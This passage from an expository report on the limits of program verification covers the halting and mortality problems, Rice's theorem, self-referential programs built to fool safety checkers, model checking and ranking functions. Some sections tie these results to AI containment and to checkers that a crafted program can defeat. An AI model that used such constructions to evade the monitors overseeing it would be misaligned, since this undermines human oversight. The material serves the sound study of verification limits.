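Much evidence supports the conjecture. According to Quanta Magazine's *Mathematician Proves Huge Result on ‘Dangerous’ Problem* (2019), mathematicians had by then tested quintillions of starting numbers without finding an exception. Work in the 1970s had shown that almost all starting numbers eventually lead to a smaller one, and in 2019 Terence Tao proved a much stronger result about how far almost all of them fall. A September 2026 result by Lech Mazur on ProofAtlas, a site for computer-checked mathematics, proves that, below any sufficiently large limit, at least a fixed positive fraction of starting numbers n reach 1 within 10.46 ln(n) steps. For a number near a million, that is about 145 steps. But a guarantee for every input has to cover the exceptions too, and "almost all" allows infinitely many of them.

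The unproved rule differs only slightly from versions by Vasilyev in which every run provably reaches 1. Vasilyev combines each tripling with the halving that always follows it, so an odd x goes to (3x + 1)/2 and an even x goes to x/2. One version changes only the odd numbers that leave remainder 9 or 15 on division by 16, which go down to (x + 1)/2 instead. This affects one whole number in eight. From 27 the values are then 27, 41, 21, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1, because 41 leaves remainder 9 and goes to 21 instead of 62. Another version changes only about 4.3% of whole numbers.

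The two remainders matter because they break up long runs of increases. Under the combined rule, 7 goes to 11, 17 and 26, and in general 2^k − 1 rises k times in a row, to 3^k − 1. Since k can be arbitrarily large, no fixed number of steps is enough for every starting number to fall below itself. From k = 4 onwards, these numbers leave remainder 15, so the changed rule lowers them at once.

Changes in the other direction can be much sparser. If the even numbers 2, 8, 12, 18, 62, 140, 210, 710 and so on go up to 3x/2 instead of down, the run from 1 goes 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 12, 18, 27 and rises forever. The rule needs to change for fewer than 36 of the numbers below a million. But changing it for only finitely many numbers never affects whether some run grows without end.

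A checker for "halts on every input" would have to handle all such variants. Vasilyev notes that questions about generalised Collatz maps, which choose a formula based on the remainder when n is divided by some fixed number, are undecidable in general. This is less surprising given Minsky's two-counter machine, which can run any program by multiplying and dividing a number by small primes.

### Halting from every configuration

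The third question, whether a machine halts from every configuration, is called the *mortality problem*. A Turing machine is *mortal* if it halts when started in any control state on any tape. The tape may contain half-finished work that the machine would never have produced itself, and it may have infinitely many marked squares. The American logician Philip Hooper proved in 1966 that no algorithm can decide which machines are mortal.

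A machine that moves right until it finds a blank square and then halts will halt on any ordinary input, because such an input fills only finitely many squares. But the machine isn't mortal, because on a tape with no blanks it moves right forever.

This example also shows why a mortal machine must have a time limit. On a row of ten marks the search takes about ten steps, on a row of a thousand about a thousand, and so on without bound. Those longer and longer rows approach an endless row, and from there the machine never halts. The same thing happens whenever a machine has no common bound on its running time, by what mathematicians call a compactness argument. *Positive First-order Logic on Words and Graphs* (2022) gives a short version, which goes roughly as follows:

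1. Suppose a machine has no common bound. Then for every n there is a configuration C_n from which it runs for at least n steps.
2. There are only finitely many control states and symbols, so infinitely many of these configurations share the same state and the same symbol under the head. Keep those and discard the rest.
3. Among the ones that remain, infinitely many agree on the two neighbouring squares as well. Keep those, then do the same for the next two squares, and continue outwards.
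4. The state and symbols chosen in this way make up one configuration, C. For every k, it agrees with infinitely many of the C_n on all squares within distance k of the head.
5. In k steps the head can't get further than k squares away. The run from C is therefore the same, for k steps, as the run from some C_n with n larger than k, and that run hasn't halted yet.
6. Since this is true for every k, the machine runs forever from C and isn't mortal.

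A mortal machine therefore has some number s such that it halts within s steps from every configuration. This replaces "for every configuration there is a time" with "there is a time that works for every configuration", which is much easier to check. Hughes (2026), in *Undecidability of Adjacent Equality for Insertion, Shuffle, and Crossover Language Operations*, explains that one can try possible bounds one after another, testing every configuration of limited size. Only the squares within distance s of the head can matter, so a machine with q states and k symbols has q × k^(2s+1) cases to test. For four states, two symbols and a bound of ten steps, that is 8,388,608 runs of at most ten steps each.

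Mortality is therefore confirmable, but halting on every ordinary input is not, even though it demands less of a machine. No procedure can confirm that a machine is not mortal in every case where this is true, because mortality would then be decidable, contrary to Hooper's theorem.

The compactness argument depends on including tapes with infinitely many marks. If only tapes with finitely many marks are allowed, the machine that searches for a blank halts from every configuration, but no single bound on its running time covers them all. Deciding whether a machine halts from all of these finite configurations is as hard as deciding whether it halts on every input. The repaired countdown similarly halts whatever number a fault puts in n, but it takes longer for larger numbers, and there is no infinite whole number to correspond to a tape with infinitely many marks.

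Hooper's theorem was hard to prove because an obvious reduction fails. That reduction would build a machine that simulates M and is mortal exactly when M halts. The simulator has to search its tape for markers at the start and end of its data, and on a tape without markers that search never finishes, even if M halts. *Topological entropy of Turing complete dynamics* (2024) describes Hooper's solution, which was to start new computations recursively in the middle of the searches. If the simulated computation halts, one of these new computations eventually halts the whole machine, even on a tape without markers.

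The common bound severely restricts a stop that must work from a corrupted state. If a shutdown routine must halt no matter what is on an unlimited tape, it must halt within some fixed number of steps s, so it can examine only the squares within s of where it starts. It can't work through a queue of unknown length, follow a list to its end or wait for a particular mark to turn up, because a fault could make the queue, the list or the wait endless. An engineer who asks only that the routine always stop eventually from such a state has in effect asked for a deadline, which is a safety property.

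The theorem doesn't show how to choose that deadline. As with ordinary halting, no program can take only a machine's size and compute a value of s large enough for every mortal machine of that size. Even with limited memory, the wait may be too long. If the repaired countdown keeps n in a 32-bit register and subtracts once a minute, a fault that sets every bit could delay the halt by more than 8,000 years.

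Mortality also covers only faults that leave the machine's rules intact. A universal machine stores its program on its tape, where a fault could replace it with an endless loop, so no universal machine is mortal. The same is true of an idealised computer that keeps all its code, including the shutdown routine, in memory that a fault can overwrite.

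## Does the limit cover correctness as well as stopping?

A program that always halts can still give wrong answers or do damage before it halts. An engineer would also want to know that a sorting program sorts correctly, or that a control program never opens a valve that must stay shut. The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation that no algorithm can answer questions of this kind for every program.

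### Rice's theorem

A program's *behaviour* consists of the visible actions it takes on each input, in order, and the answer it returns if it halts. Its running time and memory contents don't count. A property is *behavioural* if two programs with the same behaviour always either both have it or both lack it. A property is *trivial* if every program has it or no program does.

Rice's theorem is that no algorithm can decide a non-trivial behavioural property for all programs. (Rice considered only the answers that programs return, but the same proof works when their actions count too.)

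To prove it, let Z be a program that runs forever on every input and never does anything visible. Take any non-trivial behavioural property and suppose that Z lacks it. Some other program, G, must have it. For any machine M and input w, a programmer can then write:

```
program T(n):
    run M on w, with all visible actions blocked
    do whatever G does on n
```

If M halts on w, T reaches its second line and behaves exactly like G, so it has the property. If M runs forever on w, T behaves exactly like Z, so it lacks the property. A decider for the property would therefore decide whether M halts on w, which no algorithm can do in every case. If Z has the property, the same argument shows that no decider exists for the opposite property. The original property then has no decider either, because swapping its answers would give a decider for the opposite one.

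In the sorting example, G is any correct sorting program, and T sorts correctly exactly when M halts. The argument doesn't require anyone to run T, because the decider only receives T's text, which is quick to write even if M runs forever.

The proof also shows slightly more than undecidability. T behaves like Z exactly when M runs forever, and no procedure can confirm every case in which M does. Z must either meet or break any behavioural requirement, and Pérez-Acle points out that if Z meets it, no procedure can confirm all the programs that meet it, and if Z breaks it, no procedure can confirm all the programs that break it.

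### Behaviour and text

Questions about a program's text are often much easier:

| About behaviour | About text |
|---|---|
| It sorts every list correctly | It is under 1,000 characters long |
| It never opens the valve | It contains no command to open the valve |
| It gives the same answers as last year's version | It contains no loops |

Rice's theorem shows that no program can decide whether an arbitrary program has a property in the left column, but a simple one can decide any property in the right column by reading the program's text.

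Engineers often check a program's text to answer a question about its behaviour. If a program contains no command to open the valve, and has no other way to open it, then it never opens the valve. A program that does contain the command may also never open the valve, because it may never reach that line. Looking for the command is a *static check*, which is a check made before the program runs. It is also a *sound checker*, which never approves a program that lacks the property but may fail to approve some that have it.

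Pérez-Acle measured what share of safe programs still pass under this substitution, using small finite-state programs for which a graph search can determine safety exactly. Approving only programs without the forbidden command let through 71.9% of the safe programs with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five.

Algorithms can also decide some questions that concern neither text nor behaviour. For example, whether a program halts on input 5 within 1,000 steps depends on timing, and running it for 1,000 steps gives the answer. The theorem also does not apply to restricted families such as the pump controllers or the one-counter programs, because it requires a language in which T can contain any machine M.

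But a question can fall outside Rice's theorem and still be undecidable. Whether a program ever reaches line 40 depends on how its code is arranged, since a programmer could reorder the lines without changing what the program does. A program that could always answer this question would still solve the halting problem, because line 40 could come straight after a simulation of M.

### Right answers, and answers every time

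A program is *partially correct* if every answer it gives is right. It is *totally correct* if it also gives an answer on every input. Z is partially correct for any task, since it never gives a wrong answer. Partial correctness is therefore a weak guarantee for a shutdown routine, because a routine that always hangs meets it by never falsely reporting that the machine is off.

For any task that some program can do and some program can get wrong, partial and total correctness are both non-trivial behavioural properties, so neither is decidable. For partial correctness, though, a procedure can confirm every failure if a computer can check whether any given answer is right, as it can for sorting. The procedure runs the program on the first input for one step, then on the first two inputs for two steps each, and so on, which will eventually find a wrong answer if the program ever gives one.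 No procedure can confirm every partially correct program. A program that runs M on w and then returns a wrong answer is partially correct exactly when M runs forever on w, and no procedure can confirm every case of running forever.

No procedure can confirm every case of total correctness, and none can confirm every failure of it. We can prove this by changing programs A and B, from the proof about halting on every input, to return the right answer where they previously just halted. A is then totally correct exactly when M runs forever, and B fails to be totally correct exactly when M runs forever.

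### A forbidden action

Suppose that opening the valve would mix two dangerous chemicals, and call a program *safe* if it never opens it. The following program is a special case of T:

```
program RunThenOpen:
    run M on w, with all visible actions blocked
    open the valve
```

The program opens the valve exactly when M halts on w. An algorithm that could decide which programs are safe could therefore decide halting. Likewise, a procedure that could confirm every safe program could confirm every case in which M runs forever. Pérez-Acle credits the construction to Alfonseca and colleagues, who used it in an argument about containing AI.

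By contrast, we can confirm that a program is unsafe. If a program opens the valve at step 5,000, anyone who runs it for that long will see this happen. The number 5,000 is then a *certificate*, a finite piece of evidence that can be checked by a program that always halts, called a verifier. Here the verifier runs the program for 5,000 steps and checks whether the valve has opened.

A property is confirmable exactly when some verifier accepts a certificate for every program with the property and for no other program. A procedure can use such a verifier to confirm the property by trying every possible certificate in turn until the verifier accepts one. Conversely, if a procedure confirms the property, the number of steps it takes to accept a program can serve as that program's certificate.

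So watching a program run reveals any breach, but no procedure can confirm that every safe program is safe. In a live run, the valve is already open by the time an observer sees the breach, so a monitor would have to block the command first. A tester can disconnect the valve and run the program as a trial, but the trial has to end at some point, and the program might have tried to open the valve one step later.

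For random programs, a short trial is usually enough. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million of them, and about 1.6% were unsafe, leaving aside those the methods couldn't classify. A trial of eight steps caught every unsafe program with four instructions but missed 30.2% of those with 24. Trials of 128 steps or more missed none. We can infer little from these figures about a program designed to pass the trial, because a line or two of code can make it count to a billion before opening the valve.

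### What finite evidence can settle

Pérez-Acle also worked out exactly which behavioural properties are confirmable. A *record* is a finite list of visible events on finitely many inputs, such as "on input 0 it prints 7 and then opens the valve; on input 3 it returns 12". A program matches a record if its run on each of those inputs begins with the events listed for that input.

The theorem is that a behavioural property is confirmable exactly when some algorithm can generate a list of records, possibly endless, where the programs with the property are exactly those that match at least one record. It is close to the older Rice–Shapiro theorem, which covers only the answers that programs return.

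One direction is straightforward. Given such a list, a procedure can keep generating records while running the program on ever more inputs for ever longer, and return "yes" at the first match.

For the other direction, suppose that a property is confirmable. It must then meet two conditions, because otherwise the procedure that confirms it could also confirm that M runs forever on w:

1. *Further events never remove the property.* Suppose that p has the property and q lacks it, although q does everything p does, in the same order, and then more. A programmer could write a program that copies p's visible events while running M on w in the background, and that switches to the rest of q's events if M halts. This program would have the property exactly when M runs forever.
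2. *A finite part of the behaviour is enough for the property.* Suppose that p has the property but that no program showing only a finite part of p's behaviour has it. A programmer could write a program that, on input n, first runs M on w for n steps. If M hasn't halted, the program copies p while continuing to run M, and it goes silent for good once M halts. If M does halt, the program shows nothing at all on most inputs and finitely many events on the rest, so it lacks the property. If M runs forever, it behaves like p and has the property.

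An algorithm can generate the list by going through all possible records. For each record, it writes a program that produces the events in that record and nothing else, and it runs the confirming procedure on all these programs side by side. When the procedure confirms a program, the algorithm adds that program's record to the list. The first condition ensures that every program matching a listed record has the property, and the second ensures that every program with the property matches a listed record.

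The theorem gives these results for three requirements:

| Requirement | Can a procedure confirm every program that meets it? | Can a procedure confirm every program that breaks it? |
|---|---|---|
| It never opens the valve | No | Yes |
| It always eventually answers | No | No |
| It signs a log entry before acting on job 0 | Yes | No |

The requirement "never opens the valve" fails the first condition. Z does nothing, so it meets the requirement. A program that opens the valve at once does everything Z does and more, but it breaks the requirement. For programs that break the requirement, the list consists of every record in which the valve opens.

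"Always eventually answers" fails the second condition, because a record covers only finitely many inputs, and a program that answers only those inputs doesn't meet the requirement. The set of programs that break the requirement fails the first condition. Z breaks it because Z never answers, but a program that always answers does everything Z does and more, and that program meets the requirement.

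For the log entry, a record showing that the first visible event on job 0 is a signed entry is enough, because nothing the program does later can change that. This depends on how the rule is worded. If the rule were "never act on job 0 without signing first", Z would comply by never acting, and compliance would no longer be confirmable. If the rule were "sign first on every job", no finite record would cover every job.

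Pérez-Acle advises people who write rules for programs to require, where possible, something that the program visibly does, and to avoid "never" and "always eventually". This makes compliance confirmable, but often by weakening the rule. For example, a program can comply with a rule to sign its log entry and then open the valve. There is also no general way to confirm that a program breaks such a rule, so someone waiting for a signature can't in general know when to give up.

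### The program that looks for its own certificate

Since safety is not confirmable, every sound set of certificates leaves out some safe programs. The earlier example of a program that defeats an AI system's gatekeeper also shows how long such a program has to be. Let verify(t, c) be a verifier that always halts and that accepts c as a certificate for the program text t only if that program is safe. The program is:

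```
program S:
    let t be the text of this program
    for c = 0, 1, 2, ...:
        if verify(t, c) accepts:
            open the valve
```

Like the gatekeeper, the verifier can't accept any certificate for S without making a mistake, so S searches forever and is safe.

The text of S consists of the verifier, the search loop and the instructions that let S obtain its own text. Only the verifier differs between rulebooks. A sound rulebook with an n-bit verifier therefore omits a safe program of n + k bits, where k is the same for every rulebook.

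Pérez-Acle tested four certifiers. One approved any program whose text didn't contain the forbidden command, and another approved any program that halted within 1,000 steps without using it. The certifiers were 64 to 409 characters long, and each version of S was 938 to 949 characters longer than its certifier. None of the four versions performed the forbidden action in 100,000 steps.

A longer rulebook, even one that adds S as a special case, has its own S. With a wrapper of the size that Pérez-Acle used, a rulebook of ten million characters omits a safe program only about a thousand characters longer than the rulebook itself. The shortest safe program it omits may be far shorter.

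### A program whose safety depends on prime numbers

Nobody can yet certify the following program, although it is very short and doesn't refer to any checker:

```
program Goldbach:
    for n = 4, 6, 8, ...:
        if n is not the sum of two primes:
            open the valve
```

Each test finishes, because there are only finitely many pairs of smaller numbers to try. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. Pérez-Acle ran a version of it for a million steps, testing every even number up to 2,000,004, and it never performed the forbidden action. A control program that looked for a square of one million or more performed the action at step 1,001. According to *Computational results on sums of a prime with squares or cubes* (2026), computers have checked the conjecture up to 4 × 10^18.

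The conjecture was still open in November 2026, according to *A Goldbach-Type Problem for the Unitary Möbius Function* (2026). Qazaqzeh and Rawashdeh announced a proof that month in *An Elementary Proof of the Binary Goldbach Conjecture* (2026), but by early December there were no reports that other mathematicians had accepted it or that a computer had checked it.

Even the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a broader version of the conjecture about primes, is not known to settle whether any exceptions exist. Li and Liu (2026) explain in *Fourth moments of prime exponential sums and exceptional sets* that it implies the number of exceptions up to N is at most a constant times √N × (log N)³, but a single exception would be enough to open the valve.

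The program becomes provably safe if we edit it slightly to look for an even number that isn't the sum of two numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors. Repeated factors count separately, so 8 = 2 × 2 × 2 has three. Every prime qualifies, and so do many other numbers, which makes this version of the conjecture weaker. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra proved it, and the proof has passed a check in Lean, according to *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

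Undecidability only concerns infinite families of programs, so it isn't the difficulty with the original program. A proof of Goldbach's conjecture would be a certificate for this program, and a checker could accept it. Something similar has already happened with a program that runs the 744-state machine, which halts only if the Riemann hypothesis is false, and then opens the valve. Nobody could have certified that program before November 2026, but Alpöge's proof now does. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, and two independent groups of Lean experts confirmed it a day after its release.

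No computable rule can use a program's length to set a limit on how long a proof of its safety may need to be. Suppose such a rule existed for some set of axioms that never proves an unsafe program safe and can verify any finished run. An algorithm could then decide whether a program has a safety proof by checking every proof up to the limit. A programmer could write a program that applies this test to its own text, opens the valve if there is a proof, and halts with the valve shut if there isn't. If there is a proof, the program opens the valve, so the axioms have proved an unsafe program safe. If there isn't, the program halts with the valve shut, and the record of that run is a proof of its safety. Both cases are contradictions, so no such rule exists.

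## Do finite memory and time limits remove the difficulty?

The proofs so far concern programs that can use unlimited memory and time, which no real computer offers. Halting is decidable for real machines because their memory is finite, and people often object that the halting problem therefore can't matter for them.

Suppose a machine has m bits in total, including those that record which instruction comes next, and receives no input while it runs. It has 2^m possible configurations, and each one determines the next. By the counting argument used for the pump, a machine still running after 2^m steps has repeated a configuration and will loop forever. An algorithm can therefore decide whether the machine halts by running it for 2^m steps, whereas no computable rule gives a long enough waiting time for every Turing machine.

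### What 2^m steps cost

| Memory | Configurations | Time for 2^m steps at a billion per second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1,024 | about a millionth of a second |
| 300 bits | about 2 × 10^90 | about 6 × 10^73 years |
| 1 kilobyte (8,192 bits) | about 10^2466 | about 3 × 10^2449 years |

Three hundred bits hold only about 38 characters of text, but they have far more configurations than the observable universe has atoms (around 10^80). A computer running a billion steps per second could check a machine with up to 54 bits of memory in a year. A computer a thousand times faster would add only about ten bits to that limit, because each extra bit doubles the work.

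The check can end sooner if a configuration repeats early. A checker can detect this by running two copies of the program, one at twice the speed of the other. If the program enters a loop, the faster copy eventually catches up with the slower one, and their configurations match. This works well for programs that soon enter a short loop, but it doesn't help with a program that uses its memory as a counter, because a 300-bit counter goes through all 2^300 values before repeating one.

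Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, answer the finite-memory objection as it applies to AI by arguing that checking a finite computer would take a much larger one, checking that one would take a larger one still, and so on without end. "Much larger" overstates the memory needed. Running a program for 2^m steps takes m bits for the program's configuration, about m more to count the steps, and some working space, so roughly twice the memory is enough. But running 2^m steps would take impossibly long unless m is small.

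Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right about programs using up to m bits of memory must itself use at least about m bits. If the checker used much less, one of those programs would have room to run the checker on its own text and then do the opposite of what the checker predicted.

Melo and colleagues also discuss neural networks that perform a fixed amount of arithmetic on an input of fixed size. Such a network always halts. One could check whether it ever gives a forbidden answer by trying every input, but an input of L bits has 2^L possible values. For a one-kilobyte input, this is the number in the last row of the table.

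### How model checkers avoid counting

Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis explain in *Model Checking*, their lecture for the 2007 Turing Award, that for one widely used logic a model checker's search time is proportional to the size of the state graph times the length of the requirement. But the graph grows quickly as components are added. Ten independent copies of the four-state pump controller have 4^10 joint states, or about a million, and twenty copies have about a trillion. Clarke and colleagues consider roughly a million states manageable for a basic search that stores every state separately.

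Symbolic model checking handles whole sets of states at once. To find the states from which the pump is certain to stop, it starts with the set containing only STOPPED and repeatedly adds any state whose arrows all lead into the set. For the repaired controller, this adds ALARM, then RUN, then IDLE, so the pump stops from every state. For the original controller, it adds nothing, because each of the other three states has an arrow that leads outside the set.

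A symbolic checker performs these steps on formulas that describe sets. The formula "the first bit is 0" covers half the configurations of a 300-bit memory, and it is just as short for a larger memory. In 1987 Kenneth McMillan realised that storing such formulas compactly, as ordered binary decision diagrams, would make it possible to check much larger systems. Researchers used this method on systems with more than 10^20 states, and later on some with more than 10^120, about as many as a 400-bit memory has. But some sets have no compact diagram. For the middle output bit of a circuit that multiplies two n-bit numbers, the diagram always grows exponentially with n.

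Bounded model checking looks for short failures. The tool writes "the system breaks the requirement within k steps" as a logical formula and gives it to a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true. Clarke and colleagues mention a circuit with 9,510 one-bit memory cells, more than a kilobyte, in which this method found the shortest failure, 37 steps long, in 69 seconds. If the solver finds no failure within k steps, there may still be a longer one. Searching up to the system's diameter, the largest number of steps on any shortest route between two states, would be enough for a safety property, but the diameter is hard to compute.

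A third method, abstraction, merges states. Suppose the pump controller also writes a 300-bit log that it never reads. Merging all configurations with the same control state leaves the original four states, and if every run of this smaller system stops, so does every run of the real one. Merging too much can create an endless run that the real system could never follow. In that case the tool splits some of the merged states and repeats the check.

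### Why no method works for every finite system

Fearnley, Peled and Schewe (2012) point out in *Synthesis of Succinct Systems* that a state space can be exponentially larger than the circuit or program that produces it. Engineers give a model checker the circuit or program, so a search that takes time proportional to the size of the state space may take time exponential in the size of the input.

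Deciding whether a system described in this way ever reaches a given state is *PSPACE-hard*. PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve using memory polynomial in the length of the input, such as n² bits for an input of length n, with no limit on time. A problem is PSPACE-hard if every problem in PSPACE can be quickly translated into it.

Reachability is hard in this sense because any problem in PSPACE can be turned into a reachability question. For example, an algorithm that uses n² bits of memory, together with a particular input, is a finite machine with about n² bits, and a short circuit can describe how each configuration leads to the next. The algorithm answers "yes" exactly when this machine reaches a configuration marked "yes". A fast method for all reachability questions would therefore solve every problem in PSPACE quickly. Complexity theorists generally believe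 this is impossible. Clarke and colleagues note that, if they are right, no model checker can avoid the explosion in the worst case.

### How far current tools reach

Worst-case hardness doesn't tell an engineer how often a tool will fail. Competitions give some idea, although their problems aren't a random sample of real designs. *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025* (Preiner, Froleyks and Biere, 2025) reports results on circuits, after removing problems that every entrant solved within ten seconds. With an hour, 16 processor cores and 120 GB of memory per problem, the best tool, rIC3, settled 274 of 330 safety problems, proving that 175 circuits met their requirement and finding failures in the other 99. A separate program validated the evidence for all 274 answers. Of the 594 safety and liveness problems described at the same level of detail, 86 were not solved by any tool.

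rIC3 uses an algorithm called IC3, which works like most of the deciders for the five-state busy beaver machines: it looks for a set of configurations that the system can never leave and that contains no bad one. *IC3-Evolve* (2026) describes the use of a language model to improve the heuristics that guide IC3's search.

*Model Checking Contest, Results for 2026* (Kordon, Dal Zilio and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,953 instances of models of concurrent systems. The tools together computed 79.01% of the requested values, with each run limited to 16 GB of memory and 30 or 60 minutes.

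Software tends to be harder to check than hardware because its structure is less regular. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) reports on a competition with 36,402 tasks about C programs, each limited to 15 minutes of processor time. One entrant, CPAchecker, earned about 46% of the maximum score overall, but only 21% on tasks taken from software systems such as device drivers. A correct proof earned two points and a wrong one lost 32, so these scores aren't success rates, and a tool does better to give no answer than to guess.

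### Does a deadline help?

A deadline makes the question decidable even if memory is unlimited, because running a program for T steps shows whether it opens the valve in that time. Running a few thousand steps takes almost no time. The result is a full guarantee only if something outside the program, such as a monitor or a watchdog timer, cuts the program off at T.

Checking by running the program takes much longer if the guarantee has to cover many inputs. Running a program for 1,000 steps on each possible 64-bit input would take more than 580,000 years at a billion steps per second. Checking even a single input can take a long time if the deadline is long, so an engineer might hope for a checker that reads the program's text and produces an answer sooner.

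Pérez-Acle's budget theorem shows that a checker that is always right can't do this for every program. Suppose D takes the text of a program and a number T, always halts, and correctly answers "safe" if the program doesn't open the valve within T steps and "unsafe" if it does. For any T, a programmer can write:

```
program Contrary:
    let t be the text of this program
    run D on t and T, with all visible actions blocked
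    if D answers "safe":
        open the valve
    else:
        halt
```

Suppose D answers early enough for Contrary to act on the answer within T steps. If the answer is "safe", Contrary opens the valve before the deadline, so D was wrong. If the answer is "unsafe", Contrary halts with the valve shut, and D was wrong again. A checker that is always right must therefore take so long that Contrary is still waiting when the time runs out. Contrary is then safe within T steps, and D can correctly answer "safe". (Contrary will open the valve when it gets this answer, but by then the deadline has passed.)

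Contrary needs somewhat more steps to run D than D takes by itself. On the usual idealised model of a computer, the slowdown is at most a constant factor c, so D must take at least about T/c steps on Contrary. The proof adapts the time-hierarchy theorem, which shows that algorithms can solve more problems given more time.

Contrary's text barely grows with T, because only the digits of T change. Adding one digit makes T about ten times larger, and the minimum time D needs grows by about the same factor. So no checker that is always correct can run in time polynomial in the length of the program and the number of digits in T. Running the program in a sandbox also takes about T steps, so in the worst case an advance check can be faster by at most a constant factor. A checker that is much faster on every program must sometimes answer "don't know" or make a mistake.

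Pérez-Acle applies this to finite machines by setting T to 2^m, since a program with m bits of memory that hasn't opened the valve within 2^m steps never will. A checker that is always correct for that deadline needs on the order of 2^m steps on some program whose text is only about m bits long. But that program has to run the checker, which may need far more than m bits of memory. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that programs limited to m bits of memory take exponentially long to check. The argument for that claim relies on PSPACE-hardness, and therefore on the unproved belief that some problems in PSPACE have no fast algorithm.

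### Checkers against programs built to defeat them

Pérez-Acle also ran the construction. A generator took the code of a checker and produced the version of Contrary aimed at it, for eight deadlines from 8 to 1,024 steps, each twice the one before. The experiment covered eight checkers:

- One simulated the program for all T steps.
- Two simulated it for only T/2 or √T steps.
- One searched the program's text for the forbidden command.
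- One judged the program by its length.
- The other three always approved, always refused, or tossed a coin.

The full simulation took T + 1 steps and was right at every deadline, as well as on 40 harmless test cases. Each of the other seven checkers was wrong about its own Contrary at all eight deadlines. The checker that simulated T/2 steps found nothing forbidden and approved the program, which opened the valve three steps after the simulation ended. The text search found the forbidden command and refused the program, which therefore never used it. The coin-toss checker failed every time, presumably because the experiment's fixed random seed let the program reproduce the tosses.

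### Random programs

Few programs contain a copy of the checker that will check them. Pérez-Acle's 2.2 million random programs give an idea of how often short trials fail on programs that nobody designed to defeat them. About 1.6% of the programs were unsafe. The sample had 200,000 programs at each of eleven lengths, from 4 to 24 instructions. They ran on a simple machine with three registers, each of which could hold any whole number from zero up. The instructions included copying a number, adding one, jumping to another line and performing the forbidden action.

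The share of unsafe programs that a trial missed depended on its *horizon*, the number of steps it ran. It was highest for the longest programs:

| Horizon | Unsafe 24-instruction programs that the trial missed |
|---|---|
| 8 steps | 30.2% |
| 16 steps | 2.9% |
| 32 steps | 0.2% |
| 128 steps | none |

At 64 steps, the trial missed two programs in the whole sample. Unsafe programs typically acted early, with the median first breach between steps 2 and 6 at every program length. Of the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, 99% had acted by step 21. Pérez-Acle also ran all 483,641 programs of up to four instructions in a smaller version of the language, and every unsafe one acted by step 6.

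These results show that the programs in the impossibility proofs are unusual among random strings of instructions, but they are much weaker evidence about software that people write. Random instructions rarely form a long, useful loop, while ordinary programs are full of loops, counters and dates. A program that counts milliseconds in a 32-bit register and fails when the count returns to zero will pass any trial shorter than 49 days, although nobody meant to hide the fault. The programs that Pérez-Acle's methods couldn't classify may also include some that misbehave very late.

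For some rules, a longer trial doesn't help even with random programs. Pérez-Acle tested the rule that a program must publish the same output whichever of two secrets it receives. The trial ran each program once with each secret and compared the outputs so far. It wrongly rejected 5,433 compliant programs after 1,024 steps and 5,434 after 4,096. Each of these programs published the same endless sequence in both runs but at different speeds, so one run was ahead whenever the trial stopped.

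Finite memory and deadlines guarantee an answer in principle, but an engineer can get it in practice only if the system is small, the deadline is short, or the program has a structure that a tool or a person can use in a proof. For example, suppose a program sets a 300-bit counter to its largest value and subtracts one until it reaches zero. Nobody could wait for it to finish, but it is easy to prove that it will stop, because the counter goes down at every step and can't go below zero.

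## How can particular programs still be proved to stop?

The halting theorem implies that every proposed method fails on some program. However, no single program makes every method fail, because a programmer can add any given program to a checker as a special case. Someone checking a single program can use whatever argument fits it. Most proofs that a program stops are more elaborate versions of the argument about the 300-bit countdown.

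### Ranking functions

Turing described the general form of the argument in 1949, thirteen years after the undecidability proof. It uses a *ranking function*, which Urban, in *Termination Analysis*, defines as a function from a program's states to a well-ordered set whose value strictly decreases with every transition. (Here "states" means what this report calls configurations.)

An order is *well-founded* if it has no endless descending sequence, and *well-ordered* if any two different values can also be compared. The whole numbers from zero up are well-ordered, since a descent from 1,000 takes at most 1,000 steps. The integers and the positive fractions are not, because the sequences 2, 1, 0, −1, ... and 1, 1/2, 1/4, ... descend forever. A program with a ranking function can't run forever, because an endless run would produce an endless descent.

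Beyer, Jankola and Lingsch-Rosenfeld (2026), in *Transition Invariants Revisited*, use this small program as an example:

```
program Meet:
    i = 10000, j = 1
    while i - j is at least 1:
        add 1 to j
        subtract 1 from i
    halt
```

The value i − j + 1 is a ranking function for the loop. It starts at 10,000, falls by 2 in each round and reaches 0 after 5,000 rounds. We can check this without running the loop. A round starts only if i − j is at least 1, so the value is then at least 2, and subtracting 2 can't take it below 0.

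Tools can find simple ranking functions by solving for the coefficients. For this loop, a tool would write the function as a·i + b·j + c. One round changes its value by b − a, so b − a must be −1 or less. The value must also be at least 0 after any round that starts with i − j at least 1. The choice a = 1, b = −1, c = 1 meets both conditions. Farkas' lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities, turns a condition that must hold for all i and j into a finite set of constraints that a solver can handle.

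Every program that halts on every input has a ranking function: the number of steps it has left to run. The hard part is finding one that a person or tool can write down and check.

### Pairs of numbers

Nested loops often need more than one number. Beyer and colleagues give this example, in which x is a whole number:

```
program Nested(x):
    while x is above 0:
        y = 0
        while y is below x:
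            add 1 to y
        subtract 1 from x
    halt
```

We can rank the program by the pair (x, x − y). If x starts at 3, the pairs at successive tests of the inner loop are (3, 3), (3, 2), (3, 1), (3, 0), (2, 2), (2, 1), (2, 0), (1, 1), (1, 0). The second number rises when the outer loop begins a new round, but by then the first number has fallen.

This is a *lexicographic* order, which sorts pairs the way a dictionary sorts words, comparing the second numbers only if the first numbers are equal. A sequence of pairs can't descend forever in this order, because the first number can fall only finitely many times, and while it stays the same, the second can fall only finitely many times.

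A single number would also work for this program, since x(x + 1)/2 + x − y runs through 9, 8, 7 and so on down to 1. But it wouldn't work for the next one, a version of a loop in the lecture slides *transition predicate abstraction*:

```
program Choice(x, y):
    while x and y are both above 0:
        read a signal
        if the signal is "next":
            subtract 1 from x
            read a new whole number into y
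        else:
            subtract 1 from y
    halt
```

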